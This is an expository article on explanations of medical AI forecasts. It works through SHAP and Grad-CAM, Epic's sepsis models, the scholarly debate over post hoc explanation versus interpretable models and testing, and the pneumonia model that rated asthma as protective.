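# Explanations of AI forecasts in medicine: finding errors and bias, and the risk of false confidence

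## What an explanation of a forecast is, and how one is computed

An explanation of an AI forecast describes why a model produced a particular output for a particular person, or how it behaves across many people. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI. Much of its work concerns high-stakes forecasts, where a serious decision about a person depends on the predicted outcome or condition, such as death, cancer, response to a drug or a return to crime. Supporters expect explanations to help people find errors and harmful bias in these models. Critics reply that an explanation can just as easily persuade someone to follow a model that is wrong. Judging between these views requires knowing what the common methods compute, which is often less than the word "explanation" suggests.

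### A forecast too complex to follow

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. They list age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication among its inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

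That second version adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, where each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A person can follow one tree but not the whole sum, so this is a black-box model, meaning one that is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, which can be simple. Epic's first version was a regression, a weighted sum of inputs with fixed weights, so its form was fairly simple, but it was still the company's property.

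### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how each input changes the output. Rudin describes several ways to design one, including allowing only a few inputs, forcing the output to rise whenever a certain input rises, or adding up the inputs' separate effects, as generalized additive models do. A bedside score that gives two points for age over 75 and one for low blood pressure is an inherently interpretable model.

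A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a black-box model's output that a second procedure produces after training. Rudin points out that it can't match the model everywhere, since a perfect and readable copy would make the black box unnecessary. It also describes the model rather than the world. If an explanation lists low blood pressure as a factor that raised the forecast risk of death, it doesn't follow that raising the patient's blood pressure would save them.

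Claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also need to be checked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. Some researchers treated these weights as a readable record of the model's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on that.

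Feature attribution, one of the four main forms of post hoc explanation in medicine, estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP is the best-known method. Another, LIME, repeatedly hides parts of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. For images, the usual choice is a saliency map, a heat map of the parts that most affected the prediction.

Other systems retrieve past cases, so a radiologist sees earlier scans that the model rates as similar to the new one. Some image models make this comparison part of the prediction itself, so the similar cases are no longer a post hoc explanation. The newest form of explanation is a short written reason that a language model produces with its answer. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that such a reason may describe a plausible way of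 reaching the answer that the model did not use.

### The Shapley formula, worked through

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast for a particular patient and a base value, the forecast the model would give without any information about the patient.

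The difficulty is that an input's contribution depends on which inputs came before it. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when the model is given only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in the forecast when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

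A hypothetical model uses two yes-or-no factors, old age and low blood pressure, to forecast a patient's risk of death. It puts the risk at 10% for a patient with neither factor, 20% with old age alone, 16% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. The patient in this example has both, so there are 30 percentage points above the base value of 10% to divide between the two factors.

Two factors can be added in only two orders. If age comes first, it raises the forecast by 10 points, from 10 to 20, and blood pressure then adds 20. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 6 points, and age then adds 24, raising the forecast from 16 to 40. Age therefore gets 17 points, the average of 10 and 24, and blood pressure gets 13, the average of 20 and 6.

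Age alone adds 10 points, and low blood pressure alone adds 6. The remaining 14 points appear only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them evenly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that multiplies two inputs. Neither input has any effect without the other, and each gets half the credit.

Lundberg and Lee showed that no other division meets three conditions at once. The shares and the base value must add up to the forecast. A missing input must get a share of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

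The proof establishes how to divide the credit but doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent, and that definition matters a good deal in practice. Most models can't run when an input such as blood pressure is missing, so the software fills in values from other patients, called the background data, and averages the resulting forecasts.

Suppose the invented model is used on a geriatric ward, and the comparison patient is old with normal blood pressure. The starting point is now 20%. Age gets 0 points, because the comparison patient is just as old, and blood pressure gets all 20. The model, the patient and the forecast are the same, but the answer now explains why this patient's risk is higher than another old patient's, instead of why it is higher than that of someone with neither factor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both kinds of answer as valid relative to their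 baselines. That is reasonable, but a doctor who sees only the bar chart cannot tell which comparison produced it.

When two inputs nearly always occur together, the filling-in can also create patients who could hardly exist, and the attribution then depends on how the model behaves for those patients. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, reaching more than a million for 20 inputs, so the software usually works from a sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

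### Two models with the same explanation

Now compare the invented model with a second one.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| Old age alone | 20% | 27% |
| Low blood pressure alone | 16% | 23% |
| Both factors | 40% | 40% |
| Credit to age, patient with both | 17 points | 17 points |
| Credit to blood pressure, patient with both | 13 points | 13 points |

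In the second model, age adds 17 points and blood pressure adds 13 in either order, so averaging doesn't change these numbers. For the patient with both factors, the two models give the same forecast and the same SHAP explanation. For a patient with old age alone, one model forecasts a 20% risk and the other 27%. If a hospital moved patients to closer monitoring at 25%, this patient would be moved under only one of the models.

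The explanation can also mislead a doctor about the original patient. The doctor might read "13 points for low blood pressure" as the amount the forecast would drop if the pressure returned to normal. That is correct for the second model, whose forecast would fall from 40% to 27%, but the first model's forecast would fall by 20 points, to 20%.

The second model is additive, so each factor has the same effect whatever the value of the other. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show why this matters for a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. In their example, the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor can safely infer that the model would put the younger patient's risk higher if they were older only if the model is additive, at least approximately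 and for similar patients. The team plotted a counterexample in which SHAP values rise with age across similar patients, but the forecast for one of them falls when only age is increased. The SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the plot for age doesn't show this. They propose a card that shows, next to the SHAP values, how much the forecast changes when the input changes for similar patients.

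Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general version of the problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline and which handle additive models correctly. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a person who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about how the model responds to a change in an input. Raising an input with a positive share may not raise the output, and the model may still depend on an input with a share of zero.

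This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading for every real model, though the team also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend the simpler method of changing the input and rerunning the model as many times as the task needs. One extra run on a patient with old age alone would distinguish the two invented models.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, a common kind of saliency map, in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, image models that pass a picture through a series of pattern detectors. The last layer of detectors produces a stack of small grids, often 14 cells by 14, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the score for one answer, such as "pneumonia", and calculates how much it would change if each cell in each grid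 changed slightly. It averages these numbers across each grid to get that grid's weight, so a pattern that pushes the score up gets a positive weight. Then it multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero, which leaves only the areas that raise the pneumonia score. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the picture in colour. With a 14-by-14 grid, the smooth colouring a radiologist sees comes from only 196 cells. The map marks an area without showing how the model interpreted it, and whether that area drove the prediction has to be tested by experiment.

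### Faithful and plausible, trust and reliance

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it seems right to the person reading it. Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlights the tube would be faithful but implausible. If the map highlighted the edge of the lung instead, a radiologist would find it plausible, even though the model didn't use the edge to make its forecast. Durak and colleagues consider a plausible but unfaithful map the more worrying failure, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about courts, where a judge might mistake a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending forecast for the model's real reasoning. They conclude that human approval shouldn't count as evidence of faithfulness.

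Trust is an attitude toward a model, whereas reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision moves toward the model's output. A doctor who would have estimated a risk at 20% but settles on 35% after seeing a forecast of 40% has relied heavily on the model, even if they would report little trust in it on a questionnaire. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for relying on a model that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

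Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust scores can't show whether people avoid both mistakes. They found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, but 20 of those used novices, so the studies provide little evidence about experienced doctors.

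### Faults in the model, and tests that need no explanation

The tube in the X-ray is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease or outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Here the harder cases are the patients who matter most, those whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated. Group bias is a different fault, in which predictions or decisions are systematically worse for one group of people, such as patients of one race.

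The usual measure of a forecasting model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model of ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make a woman at extreme risk appear safe.

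A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. At the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 for Epic's second sepsis model. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only one in five flagged cases was sepsis.

A tester can look for group bias by calculating the AUC for each group separately. Dutta and colleagues did this for the same model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, using the definition of sepsis from the model's training. This is partly reassuring, but a model that understated every Black patient's risk by half would have the same AUC among Black patients, so the tester also has to compare forecast risks with actual outcomes.

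External validation means testing a model on data from places or times that supplied none of its training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025) complain in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that many promising medical models are never tested this way. Such tests can reveal poor performance without an explanation of any single forecast. In outside evaluations, the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found lower and more variable results across Epic's models than the company had reported.

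The second sepsis model performed better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the AUCs are better evidence of how well it works on later patients in the same system than of how well it would work in a new one.

### Three uses of an explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name. Explanations have at least three uses that need to be distinguished, because the same explanation can work for one and fail for another.

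A developer looking for faults wants to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to the model, and a messy or baffling one may be the most valuable. Developers can also rerun the model on altered inputs, search the training data and test the model on patients from elsewhere.

A clinician or patient deciding whether to follow a prediction has one case, little time and usually no way to see how the model works internally. An explanation helps them if it lets them tell right forecasts from wrong ones, and faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although no highlight would accurately show how the model reached its answer. A faithful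 list of inputs, however, can look equally sensible beside a good forecast and a bad one.

An organisation may need an explanation to satisfy a statute or a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, for example, will require makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output. A hospital supplier could provide SHAP charts for this purpose even if nobody had used them to find a fault or change a decision about a patient.

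## The arguments for and against relying on explanations in medicine

Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether doctors should use forecasts that nobody can explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question published over six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend toward one. Some of the disagreement disappears once writers specify who would use the explanations, because several well-known critics of giving doctors explanations still want developers to have them.

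### The case for explanations

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) is one of the fullest defences of relying on explanations. It concerns software that advises a doctor, who then decides. Amann and colleagues assume that every model makes errors, however well it has been tested. Some errors are random, and others are systematic, because the patients differ from the people in the training data. They also assume that a doctor who sees which factors produced a recommendation can judge whether those factors make clinical sense, and so can settle a disagreement with the model whichever side is wrong. They conclude that doctors have a duty to prefer explained models wherever explanation is possible, because an unexplained model makes it harder for them to protect patients from its mistakes.

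The second premise is true of only some errors. Amann and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors. If a model forecasts a low risk of death because a patient is young and has normal blood pressure, and the patient dies anyway, the explanation would have looked as sensible as it did for the many similar patients who lived.

Amann and colleagues also want explanations for developers, who could use them to catch shortcuts before a model reaches patients. Their medical example is a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that read chest X-rays well there but badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that staff used for the sickest patients. Rudin, though a critic of post hoc explanations, agrees that such an explanation would have exposed the fault. By Amann and colleagues' account, however, the fault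 was discovered when the model failed at other hospitals. An explanation might have revealed it sooner and more cheaply, but that is a smaller benefit than finding a fault that no other test would find.

According to the argument from consent, patients can consent only to what they understand, and they depend on their doctor to explain it. A doctor can't explain how an opaque model reached its recommendation, so the patient's consent would be defective. Amann and colleagues add that a model might be optimized for survival when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering, and that the patient needs to be able to find this out.

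Yet they ask doctors to tell patients, at minimum, what information the model takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can say all of that about a black box. The documentation should also state whether the model forecasts survival or suffering. Opponents in Blackman and Veerapen's review reply more broadly that consent has always required knowing a treatment's risks and benefits, but never its mechanism.

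Another argument concerns who is responsible for a mistake. Amann and colleagues fear that if doctors can't question a recommendation, they may follow it to avoid blame for overruling it. Others in the review worry about a doctor who is sued after following a model and can't tell the court why its advice seemed reasonable. One reply is that a court's experts would learn more from the training data, the test results and the regulator's file than from a chart of the inputs that influenced the model's output. That seems right for a defect in the product, but those records are less helpful to a doctor who has to decide quickly whether to overrule the model. The doctor's own reasons for the decision would still count in court, though.

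Later defenders have made more limited claims. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how a model behaves, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones. Trials with clinicians have begun to test the claim about accuracy.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, published in July 2026, proposes requiring explanations only for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical care and emergency triage. It cites the failures of Epic's sepsis model as a reason. But outside tests had already revealed the model's poor performance, so the example supports such testing at least as much as explanations.

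### False hope and ersatz understanding

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known argument against this position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explanation methods fail in ways that can mislead a doctor about an individual patient, and are therefore unlikely to produce the trust, transparency and protection from bias that supporters expect. They see rigorous testing, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to pursue those goals, and conclude that explanations should not be a condition of using a model in the clinic.

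The argument depends largely on the word "directly". Explanations of many single forecasts might offer clues to group bias, but somebody would still have to compare forecasts with outcomes in each group. The conclusion also applies only to current methods and to decisions about individual patients, so a better method could overturn it.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, are more worried about how explanations affect the people who read them. A doctor who reads an unfaithful explanation may falsely feel that they now understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They think this can leave the doctor worse off than ignorance would, because people turn partial reasons into a convincing story and become overconfident.

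Their other objections are more technical. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. A medical device may also contain several black boxes in sequence, so anyone tracing a mistake would have to combine several partial explanations, any of which might be wrong. And if regulators allowed only models that a simpler model can closely imitate, they would exclude some of the most accurate models for images and genetic data.

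Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should examine how a device performs when its intended users use it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also propose letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. Their example is a decision aid for parents whose baby may be born at the edge of viability. The parents and a specialist can use it together to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend rerunning the model on changed inputs, though the results still describe the model and not the patient's body.

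Babic and colleagues' claim about ersatz understanding is psychological, and they support it mainly with general findings on how people reason. Experiments are needed to show whether doctors experience ersatz understanding, and how often.

### Auditors and doctors

In a September 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises, Ghassemi warned that seemingly transparent advice can make doctors overconfident, but favoured using explanations to audit models and monitor them for flaws and bias. On this view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like the one in front of them. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for researchers, who can use rough explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system.

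A wrong explanation can also do more harm when a doctor relies on it than when a developer does. A doctor misled by a heat map on a ward round may give a patient the wrong treatment, whereas a developer can discover the mistake by experiment and lose only a few hours.

So Amann and Ghassemi largely agree about developers and disagree mainly about what to show doctors. The two roles overlap somewhat, because Amann and colleagues expect doctors who notice a strange explanation to report it, which would make them auditors too. For that to work, hospitals would need to collect the reports and developers would need to test the suspicions.

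Afroogh and more than 40 colleagues, including Ghassemi, went further in 2026 and called for the field to move beyond explainable AI. They again object to post hoc explanations meant to win a user's trust, but grant that the same tools help with debugging. They extend Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and argue that any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

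The argument is sound, but an approximation can still be useful, as an incomplete weather map is, if it is good enough for the decision. A doctor with a single chart has no way to check whether it is.

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with certification by qualified experts, who would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes under agreed protocols. They would keep technical study of how models work, but would not present the results as explanations of disease. They also cite the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who reviewed 34 explanation systems and found that users gained most from interactive ones, which were also the rarest. Certification would suit a patient who wants to know whether a tool is generally reliable, but it doesn't settle what a doctor should do when a certified tool and a careful examination disagree.

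### Replacing the black box

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use an inherently interpretable model instead of a black box, with or without explanations, because an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists. Rudin's other reason is that a doctor can't tell where a post hoc explanation departs from the model. If the explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for one in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which. Rudin suggests a rule that would bar companies from selling a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed as well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate an interpretable alternative was.

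The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. One piece of evidence is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and correcting them.

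Amann and colleagues reply that older, simpler methods do perform worse in many applications. Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument. Let $F$ be the set of all possible models for a task and $I$ the interpretable ones among them. Searching a smaller set can never produce a better best result:

$$\min_{f \in I} \text{error}(f) \;\geq\; \min_{f \in F} \text{error}(f)$$

They infer that requiring explainability can't improve on the best available performance and may reduce it. The inequality is correct, but its two sides can be equal, and it compares the best models that could exist. Developers have data from a limited number of patients and never know which model is best. A restriction that stops a model from learning quirks of one hospital's records may give them a better model in practice.

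Rudin's own theoretical argument explains why the two sides might often be nearly equal. The "Rashomon set" is the set of all models whose accuracy comes within some small margin of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $f^{*}$ is the most accurate model found and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. With limited data, many different models fit about equally well, so this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model. By this argument, an interpretable model is likely to exist for any particular disease, but it isn't guaranteed. Rudin admits that finding one can take heavy computation and expert time.

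Images are harder, because no doctor can make sense of a weighted sum of a million pixels. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to the head of a clay-colored sparrow and the throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the similarity scores to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, and a team that included Rudin later made one for breast masses on mammograms.

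This is a serious but partial answer for images. The network still calculates each similarity score in a way nobody can read. A radiologist learns that the model scored two shadows as similar, but not whether it compared their edges or their brightness. Rudin offers no comparable design for text. The New York project used free-text repair tickets, but the team first turned them into meaningful features, and doing the same with a doctor's notes would lose much of what they say about a patient.

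In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares interpretable design with post hoc explanation and with reliance on test results alone, and sides with Rudin. Grote is concerned about opacity for practical reasons, because it makes it harder to build models that work in new places and for doctors to combine a forecast with their own judgment.

Readable models can still make people overconfident. Ghassemi's talk cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the formula behind a model's answer. That result counts against interpretable models as well as post hoc explanations.

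Babic and colleagues accept Rudin's conclusion for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses forecasts of kidney damage to choose who gets one, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because they think the patients who miss out are owed rules that were clear in advance. For a tool that detects irregular heartbeats, they would choose the more accurate black box.

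### The comparison with drugs

Medicine already uses many treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen identify as one of the two leading figures in the debate, argued from this fact in 2019 that careful testing matters more than explanation. Doctors have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood without knowing how it works. Theories of how a treatment works have also often been wrong. Surgeons once preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

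Babic and colleagues add that many doctors don't know the details of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but trust a drug because a regulator approved it and other experts keep examining it.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against London's charge. A related objection in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that an accurate forecast doesn't by itself improve anyone's health, because doctors may ignore or misread it. That is a reason to test models as researchers test drugs, by measuring how their use affects patients' health.

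Few medical AI models have passed a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices on the American market had got there through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. Trials are what make an unexplained drug acceptable, so the comparison with drugs can't justify trusting an unexplained model that hasn't been through one.

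The comparison with drugs is also weaker when a model is used somewhere new. A tablet of lithium has the same chemistry in every hospital. A model that has stopped learning doesn't change either, but its inputs depend on local cameras, laboratory habits and record-keeping, and the link between those inputs and the disease can change too. Blackman and Veerapen quote Grote's example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs in a poorly lit Thai hospital. A model can also become less reliable over time, as in Ghassemi's example of a pandemic that arrives before anyone has updated the model. Drugs vary in their effects as well, but it is hard to think of an approved one that works well in one city and no better than a placebo in the next. Epic's first sepsis model came close to that in outside evaluations.

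Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem of poor training data, which an explanation can't repair. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as they can check whether a drug trial included anyone of the patient's age. This is a fair reply, and it means a hospital needs local tests and continued monitoring whether or not a model comes with explanations.

Still, knowing a mechanism helps people predict failures. Codeine relieves pain mainly because an enzyme in the liver turns some of it into morphine. Once researchers knew this, they could predict that codeine would do little for people who lack the enzyme and could be dangerous for people whose enzyme is unusually active. They could not have identified either group from a trial that reported only the average effect.

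The same is true of the Mount Sinai model. According to Rudin, it was picking up the word "portable" on the X-rays, a sign of the equipment used. Anyone who knew that could predict errors at a hospital that used portable machines for different kinds of patients than Mount Sinai did. This is the best reason to look inside a model that has passed its tests. But it requires a faithful account of what the model uses across many patients, which an auditor can check by experiment. A chart explaining the prediction for a single patient may give only a false sense of understanding, much like the mistaken theory behind the breast operations.

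### What patients want to know

Most of these arguments are made on patients' behalf. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) ask what patients themselves would want explained. They borrow the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation succeeds only if it supplies what the listener is missing. For example, an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the reply that all men are mortal, because adults already know that.

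A patient facing a serious decision may want to know how certain a diagnosis is. The doctor can answer with the model's record of accuracy and the reasons for following it. Another patient, who expected a different disease, may want to know why the doctor ruled it out. Ploug and Holm argue that current methods rarely answer the second question, because they list the features that matter for one diagnosis without comparing it with the alternative. They overstate the point when they describe these explanations as generally about the whole system, since SHAP and LIME explain single forecasts. But SHAP compares the patient with a set of background patients, rather than comparing the diagnosis with the disease the patient expected.

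A suspicious patient may ask who made the model, whether anyone has tested it for racial bias and whether it works for people like them. Explaining the model's inner workings would not tell them who made it, and test results are better evidence on the other two questions. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle position and proposes minimum standards of explanation based on what doctors and patients need. Ploug and Holm's examples suggest that much of what patients need is information about testing and the doctor's judgment.

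Some patients think their diagnosis is wrong and want to contest it. Amann and colleagues treat explanation as the way to challenge a model, but Ploug and Holm expect it will rarely affect a patient's grounds for a challenge. Such patients usually suspect that something went wrong in their own case, and a right to a second opinion may serve them better.

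## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A 1990s project to forecast pneumonia deaths found a fault that testing at other hospitals would probably have missed, unlike the fault in the Mount Sinai X-ray model.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Each record contained 46 inputs, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352.

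One of the eight was a list of if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of such a rule: if a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is at high risk. On one of the project's data sets, the program also learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Neither of these early papers mentions the asthma rule. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Caruana had worked on the original project.

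### True of the records, dangerous as a rule

Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. The rule that asthma was protective therefore accurately described the records. But the researchers planned to use the model's forecasts to decide who needed a hospital bed, and following that rule would mean sending home some of the people who most needed one.

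The models estimated the first of these two probabilities, while the decision depends on the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, usual hospital care}) \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, treatment at home})$$

Cooper and colleagues knew that their records covered only hospital patients, so they explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The assumption fails for patients with asthma if their low risk is a result of the hospital care.

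Testing the model on held-out patients can't reveal the problem, because the same hospitals treated those patients in the same way. A model that ignored asthma would probably score slightly worse on that test. External validation wouldn't help much either if hospitals elsewhere also treated asthma patients quickly, and the records already came from 23 states. The ideal test would randomly assign patients to hospital or home, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical. They planned to study records that included patients treated at home, and suggested a trial in which only some doctors would see the forecasts. Either study could have exposed the fault without anyone inspecting the model, though the trial might have harmed some patients first.

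The intensive-care explanation is a medical judgment that nobody seems to have tested on these records. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, say more cautiously that earlier and more intensive care could be the reason. The neural network was never used on patients, so nobody has measured the harm it would have done, though it is reasonable to infer it.

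### Why the project rejected its most accurate model

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. Cooper and colleagues also compared how often patients died after a model had predicted they would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

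The network had learned from the same kind of records as the rules, so the team assumed that it had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other such patterns it contained. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them, which would have counted against admitting them. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

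The researchers could also have changed the asthma entry from yes to no for some patients and rerun the network, which would have shown directly whether it had learned the pattern. They could have done the same for all 46 inputs, but the results would have covered only the patients and combinations of inputs they tried, because in a neural network any input can alter the effect of any other. They first noticed the problem in the readable rules, but a thorough audit of the network might also have found it.

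### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model that also included pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$, or $p$, is the forecast probability of death, $g$ converts it to log odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline. Each curve $f_j$ shows how many points one input adds or subtracts at each of its values, and each heat map $f_{ij}$ does the same for two inputs together.

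The training program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that input. It then searches for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can see the whole model in 56 pictures. One pair is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk, but among the others risk rose with age.

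| Model, tested on 4,352 patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

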